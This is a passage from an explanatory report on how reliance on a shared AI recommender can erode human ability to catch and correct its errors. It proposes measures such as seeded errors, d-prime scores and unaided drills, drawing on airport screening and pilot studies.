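Everything so far about the effects of sharing a model comes from mathematics, simulation or argument. Observations from real life are much more limited.

Kallel and El Louadi discuss a study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the theory of knowledge collapse, because an answer in a private chat helps only one person. But the study didn't measure how much programmers knew, and they may be sharing what they learn in places that researchers can't see, such as a company's internal pages.

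Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in people's messages fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower, although in some cases it grew over time. Qiu and colleagues regard this as the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop between models and users. But the new versions might also have attracted different users or tasks, and a narrower range of questions doesn't mean that people hold false beliefs. The researchers also ran a test in which one small language model played 100 simulated people. The simulated people's opinions converged, but the opinions of people who differ more from one another might not.

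There is even less direct evidence for gradual disempowerment. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper describes a possible future without giving a probability or timetable. The article contrasts the paper with an MIT report, published in April, which found that workers at more than 20 companies spent more of their time supervising automated systems but found no consistent change in the skills they needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

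### Rivals and public bodies

When one lender makes a mistake, its rivals can profit from correcting it, so the whole industry won't necessarily repeat it. If all lenders refuse boatyards, the first to discover that boatyards repay their loans can choose the best of them without competition. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this limits the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm with new information can find good candidates the others have overlooked.

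But the reward depends on how long the discovery stays secret. In the earlier example, testing 100 refused businesses was worthwhile if the lender thought there was at least a 6% chance that its model was badly wrong. That assumed the lender would keep all the new borrowers. If four rivals copied it straight after the test and the five split the new borrowers equally, the chance would have to be at least about 20%.

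Competition can also discourage the lender from keeping its capacity to correct the model's mistakes. The lender must pay officers every year to review files unaided, though the fault they would catch may never occur. A rival without such officers can offer cheaper loans. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressure to drive out firms that insist on close human oversight. Competition may therefore penalize spending on protection against rare failures, even though it favors exploration that soon benefits the firm doing it.

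A public body faces neither pressure in the same way. Parents in Allegheny County can't take their case to a rival child-welfare hotline, so the county won't lose them if its risk score is wrong. It also won't lose them to a cheaper competitor if it keeps experienced screeners, though it may have to cut costs to stay within budget. The county has to rely on courts, auditors, voters, the press and comparisons with other counties for outside correction. If every county bought the same tool, those comparisons would be much less informative. A state could keep some of them informative by having a few counties use a different tool or no tool.

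## Indicators of erosion

How often officers override the recommender is the easiest thing to count, but it is a very poor measure of whether they can correct it. Suppose 200 of the lender's 10,000 recommendations are wrong and officers override 200, an override rate of 2%. At that same rate, they would catch about 4 of the errors (2% of 200) if they chose which recommendations to override at random, and all 200 if their judgment were perfect.

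Officers who override at random will also reverse about 196 correct recommendations. The lender then makes 392 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as it would make if its officers followed every recommendation.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. A fall from 4% to 2% could mean that officers have stopped paying attention, that the vendor has fixed many of the errors, or that officers now make fewer bad overrides. The few bail judges who outperformed their algorithm overrode it about as often as the judges who did worse.

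### Eight proposed indicators

The lender could instead test each of the four abilities that make up its capacity to correct, and track how much it explores. The indicators in this table are proposals, not established tests of erosion.

| Ability | Measure | Baseline | How it could mislead | Likely to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of seeded errors caught | Catch rate and false alarms in the recommender's first months | Officers learn to recognize the tests | Early |
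| Diagnose | Unaided performance on old files | The same officers' results before they had the recommender | Old files leave out businesses the lender refused | Late |
| Diagnose | Time to explain an unfamiliar fault | Time taken on equally hard faults in the first year | The average ignores officers who never find the fault | Late |
| Propose | Number and variety of alternatives written down before seeing the recommendation | Lists written before the recommender arrived | Officers pad their lists with near-duplicates | Fairly early |
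| Propose | Share of final choices that were not on the recommender's list | Share in the first year | A better list also lowers the share | Early |
| Act | Time from detecting a fault to changing practice | Past corrections to the lending manual | The average ignores faults that nobody has fixed | Depends on management |
| Act | Speed and accuracy in drills with the system off | A drill in the first month | Staff prepare for drills they know about | Late, unless the lender cuts jobs |
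| Explore | Share of cases decided for learning | Unusual loans made before the recommender arrived | Nobody studies the results | Early |

The best time to collect most of these baselines is before an organization adopts the recommender or soon afterward, when managers have little reason to worry about erosion. A lender that didn't collect them then could compare its officers with new hires from lenders that don't use a recommender, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

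### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that an organization inserts to test whether reviewers catch it. A lender could take the old file of a boatyard that repaid its loan, change the names and dates, and attach a recommendation to decline based on three winter months. An officer who signs the refusal harms nobody, because there is no applicant. If the lender instead alters the recommendation on a live application, it must intercept the signed decision before it goes out.

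Real errors would be a better test, but finding them takes a lot of staff time. To find 50 at an error rate of 2%, the lender would have to review about 2,500 files in full. At three hours per file, that would take more than four officers a year.

The number of seeded errors determines how small a decline the lender can detect. Suppose officers catch a share *p*₁ of *n* seeded errors in one round and *p*₂ of *n* in a later round. The standard error of the difference is

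√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With 50 errors in each round, a fall from 80% to 60% has a standard error of √(0.16/50 + 0.24/50), or about 0.089. The fall is therefore about 2.2 times its standard error, and a gap of two or more standard errors would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The next table gives this ratio for other numbers of errors and for a smaller decline.

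| Seeded errors per round | Fall from 80% to 60%, in standard errors | Fall from 80% to 70%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Fifty seeded errors per round is close to the minimum. If officers' true catch rate had fallen to 60%, the measured fall would still be less than two standard errors about 40% of the time, by chance. With 80 errors per round, the risk of missing the decline this way drops to about 20%. These figures apply only to the officers as a group. If ten officers share the files, each will see only five of the 50 seeded errors, too few to judge anyone individually.

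The lender also needs to count false alarms, since an officer who objected to every recommendation would catch every seeded error. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called *d*′, equal to *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An officer who catches 80% of errors and objects to 5% of correct recommendations has a *d*′ of 2.5.

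Suppose the catch rate then falls to 60%. If the false alarm rate has also fallen, to 1%, *d*′ is 2.6. The officer can still tell good recommendations from bad ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to object, perhaps because every override requires a memo. If the false alarm rate is still 5%, *d*′ has dropped to 1.9, and the officer has become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

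Even a lower *d*′ may reflect inattention rather than lost knowledge. To find out, the lender could tell officers that the next batch of files contains several errors. If officers then catch 80% again, they still have the knowledge and weren't using it. If they still catch only 60% when looking hard, erosion is a more likely explanation.

### False threat images at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Screeners who check X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so many airports project pre-recorded images of weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this keeps screeners alert, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of the projected weapons must retrain and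 pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of them, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

These tests may improve detection as well as measure it. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra test displays and told them afterward where the T had been. False alarms stayed very low.

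In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the test displays. Students became much better at finding a letter that appeared in all of the tests but no better at finding one that never appeared in them. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in tests, which may explain the difference. A final experiment indicated that the tests helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

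Loan files are very different from letters on a screen, but the lender could face the same problem. If most of its seeded errors involve winter bank statements, officers will learn to check for them. Their catch rate will rise, but they may be no better at spotting a data feed that has started returning zeros.

The tests could also make officers more alert, so that the catch rate overstates their performance without tests. This effect would probably be smaller at the lender than in the laboratory. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the scattered tests raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Adding 50 seeded errors to the lender's 10,000 files would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 2% to about 2.5%.

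### How staff learn to pass

Officers can also pass a test by recognizing it as a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 false threat images. After correcting for the mix of images in the sample, they found that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, because screeners found two thirds of the images realistic.

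Reviewers might likewise recognize a seeded loan file because it mentions an old interest rate, arrives at the end of every quarter or contains a mistake far cruder than any the recommender makes. They may also warn one another. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran undercover tests in which local people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the TSA found earlier results from one such program unreliable and concluded that the pass rates were probably higher than screeners' true performance. The TSA later hired a contractor to run independent tests.

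The lender could check whether officers have merely learned the test by including kinds of error that it kept out of every earlier round. Suppose 40 of the 50 seeded errors are of familiar kinds and 10 are new. If officers catch 85% of the familiar errors and 55% of the new ones, the overall rate is 79%, almost the same as the earlier 80%. But the gap between 85% and 55% suggests that they have learned the test. Ten new errors are too few to establish this in one round, so the lender would have to combine several rounds or use more new errors.

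Keeping a test at the right difficulty can hide a decline. According to the 2016 audit, the TSA may replace a threat image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, and may adjust an image that people miss too often. This makes sense for training, but if screeners got worse and the TSA made the images easier in response, the detection rate might stay the same. The lender should therefore keep some errors unchanged for years, and show each one to a given officer only once.

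The testing program may also lapse. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no results from false threat images in the 2013 fiscal year. When some airports installed new X-ray machines, software problems led staff to turn the images off for long periods. A lender should record how many seeded errors officers received, because a catch rate might look good even if it covers only three branches out of ten.

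In 2017 the TSA decided that false threat images kept screeners vigilant but were a poor guide to what their training should cover. The same may be true of seeded errors at the lender, which can show that officers miss certain mistakes but not which part of the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Explaining a fault

A study of airline pilots shows why an organization should test people's ability to notice faults separately from their ability to diagnose them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

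| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true height | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator pointed the wrong way | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

These pilots would have scored almost perfectly on a test that measured only whether they noticed problems. But 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height, including all five who hadn't looked at the other altimeters. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

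In the 2014 study mentioned earlier, pilots' manual skill had lasted better than their ability to keep track of the situation. Only two of them ever practiced with all the automation off, and only one of the 16 navigated an arrival, an approach and a missed approach by older methods without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for the same pilots, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost. It does suggest that a useful drill would vary the problems. Pilots who had practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who hadn't, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A lender that drilled its officers on winter bank statements every year might also see no improvement.

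The lender could test diagnosis by planting a fault that its officers have never seen, such as a recommender that counts an owner's deposits as sales. It would then show them a few of the resulting recommendations and time how long they take to find the cause. Suppose eight out of ten officers succeed in the first year, in a median of 50 minutes, but only four succeed five years later, in a median of 30. The median has improved because only the quickest officers still find the fault. A better measure would be the share who find it within a fixed time, say two hours.

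Each round needs new faults because officers will already know the old ones, but the new faults may be harder. To check for this, the lender could give each year's faults to a few experienced outside officers who don't use the recommender. If the outside officers take no longer than in earlier years but the lender's own officers do, the faults haven't become harder.

Unaided performance is easier to measure. The lender can test officers on the old loan files suggested earlier for practice, since it knows how those loans turned out. It should include some files from markets that have since changed, because an officer may assess ordinary restaurants well but be unable to adapt to anything new.

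Aviation also offers some guidance on how often to test. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand–eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognizing problems. American rules likewise let pilots go almost two years without flying if they fly by sight and carry no passengers, but only six months if they fly by instruments. The TSA is stricter with its screeners, who must retrain if they haven't performed a task for 15 days in a row. Nobody knows the right interval for loan officers, but testing twice a year whether they can diagnose faults would be a reasonable start.

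Staff can practice working without automation on the job. Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage pilots to occasionally switch off the autopilot and other automation. The lender could similarly hide the recommendation on a random sample of live files until officers had decided, which would measure their unaided performance and give them some practice.

### Alternatives and trials

The lender could measure what officers can propose by asking them to list every workable way of financing an applicant before they see the recommendation. It should count variety as well as number. Suppose an officer lists three loans that differ only in length, plus a lease, a supplier's guarantee and an equity stake. If the three loans are treated as one idea, the effective number introduced earlier is about 3.5 for these six options. If the same officer lists six loans that differ only in length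 five years later, there are still six options but the effective number has fallen to 1.

The lender should also pool the lists and count the distinct options across all its officers. Someone must then judge which options would work, or officers can easily raise their scores by writing down anything that comes to mind.

The share of final choices that weren't on the recommender's list shows whether officers' ideas affect decisions. This share could fall because officers have stopped thinking of alternatives, or because the vendor has added leases to the list. To tell which, the lender could compare each final choice with the options the recommender would have offered in its first year. If officers choose options outside that original list as often as they used to, the share has probably fallen because the list now includes options that officers used to propose themselves.

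An organization can measure exploration by the share of cases it decides in order to learn from the result. If the lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse, the share is 1% of its 10,000 cases. It should count a case only if someone wrote down beforehand what question the loan would help answer and when they would look at the result. Otherwise a manager could meet a 1% target by relabeling ordinary loans as experiments.

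### Acting on a fault

Organizations can be good at finding faults but very slow to fix them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a separate 2019 audit, examined a process the TSA had set up in 2015 to address weaknesses in airport security. TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found through undercover tests, but by September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on the problem. GAO attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines.

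The TSA had completed no fixes, so it could not have calculated an average time to complete one. The lender should therefore include faults that are still open, for example by reporting how many have lasted more than 90 days. It should also record separately how long it took to confirm the fault, put someone in charge, choose a remedy and change actual decisions. A long delay before anyone takes charge is usually a management problem, while a long delay in finding a remedy is more likely to indicate a loss of skill.

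Drills in which officers work without the recommender's proposals test whether the lender could manage without it. About forty applications arrive each working day. If only four officers remain and each full review takes three hours, they can review fewer than ten a day. The drill will show a severe staff shortage even if all four are excellent, so the lender should report speed and accuracy separately. The lender can keep the recommender running but hidden from the officers, and review in full the cases where its proposals differ from their decisions.

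### Early and late signs

Measures of officers' behavior will probably change before measures of their skill. An officer can stop suggesting unusual loans within a month of getting a recommender but will take longer to forget how to assess one. The share of cases decided for learning and the share of choices from outside the list should therefore fall first. Officers may also miss seeded errors early on, because they can become less attentive long before they lose knowledge. Unaided performance and the ability to explain unfamiliar faults should decline later, as officers forget and experienced colleagues leave.

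Financial losses may be the last indicator to appear. In the main scenario of *The Capability Transfer*, the firm's capacity to do work that AI can't do is down by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050, while its output is down by only 1.5% to 9%. This order is a prediction, because the figures come from a model and no study seems to have tracked all the indicators in one organization.

The early signs are the easiest to act on but the weakest evidence of erosion. If the lender has stopped making experimental loans, it can start again next month, and its officers may not have lost any skill. It is much stronger evidence if the officers can no longer explain an unfamiliar fault, but rebuilding that skill could take years.

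The pattern across indicators also helps show what to fix. Robodebt would have scored well on noticing and diagnosing errors but very poorly on the time it took to change practice. A lender with similar results should look at its managers' incentives before it pays for more training.

### Specialization without erosion

Falling scores among individual officers don't always mean the lender has lost anything. Suppose it has twenty officers, each of whom catches 80% of seeded errors in boatyard files. Ten years later, three have become specialists who catch 90%, while the other seventeen catch 30%. The average score has dropped from 80% to 39%.

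But if the seventeen officers know their limits and pass 90% of boatyard files to a specialist, the lender catches 90% of the errors in those files and 30% of the errors in the rest. That is 84% overall, so the lender has become slightly better at correcting the recommender, and most of its officers have time to learn something else.

When specialization is harmless, individual scores fall but the lender's overall results hold steady. The lender should still find errors, explain new faults and produce varied alternatives as well as it did before. If individual scores and overall results both fall, erosion is more likely.

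This arrangement depends on officers recognizing which files to refer to the specialists. If they refer only half, the lender's catch rate drops to 60%. It also depends on the specialists being available, so the lender should sometimes run the test while they are on vacation. The test should also include faults outside every specialist's area, because a group of narrow experts might handle every familiar problem but be unable to handle a new one.

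### Other lists of measures

Battu lists measures that researchers could use to test the model of adaptive capacity. Several match the proposals here, including the number and diversity of solutions people try, their unaided performance after conditions change, and the time they take to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Battu also suggests measuring how quickly people recover, how often they successfully switch to a new way of working, and how much that switch costs. These measures are useful, but the lender could collect some of them only after a major change.

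Battu's list has no direct test of whether people notice a wrong recommendation or have the authority to act on it. This is reasonable because the model concerns adaptation in general rather than the correction of one system. But the model does suggest that the lender should improve its tests by recording each officer's history with the recommender, since past reliance matters in the model as well as current use.

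Organizations are more likely to come across a checklist than a model. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) contains training materials for engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers. Its checklist covers whether measures are in place to stop users from relying too heavily on an AI system and to prevent the loss of human expertise. Eight of the 119 measures in an accompanying list address these problems. They include explaining when people should question the AI's output, designing the interface to discourage hasty approval, and making sure the system doesn't penalize people for rejecting its suggestions.

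These are sensible precautions, but none of the eight requires an organization to test whether its people can still do the work, so the lender could adopt them all and still have officers who catch 4 errors out of 200. The closest to such a test is a periodic review of how much people rely on the system as it changes or expands.

Prégent and Grinbaum present both lists as incomplete aids to discussion and warn against using them as checklists. Their measures are precautions that may prevent erosion, and the proposed indicators show whether those precautions worked. For instance, the lender could test an interface redesigned to discourage hasty approval by introducing it at half its branches and comparing how many seeded errors officers caught with and without it.
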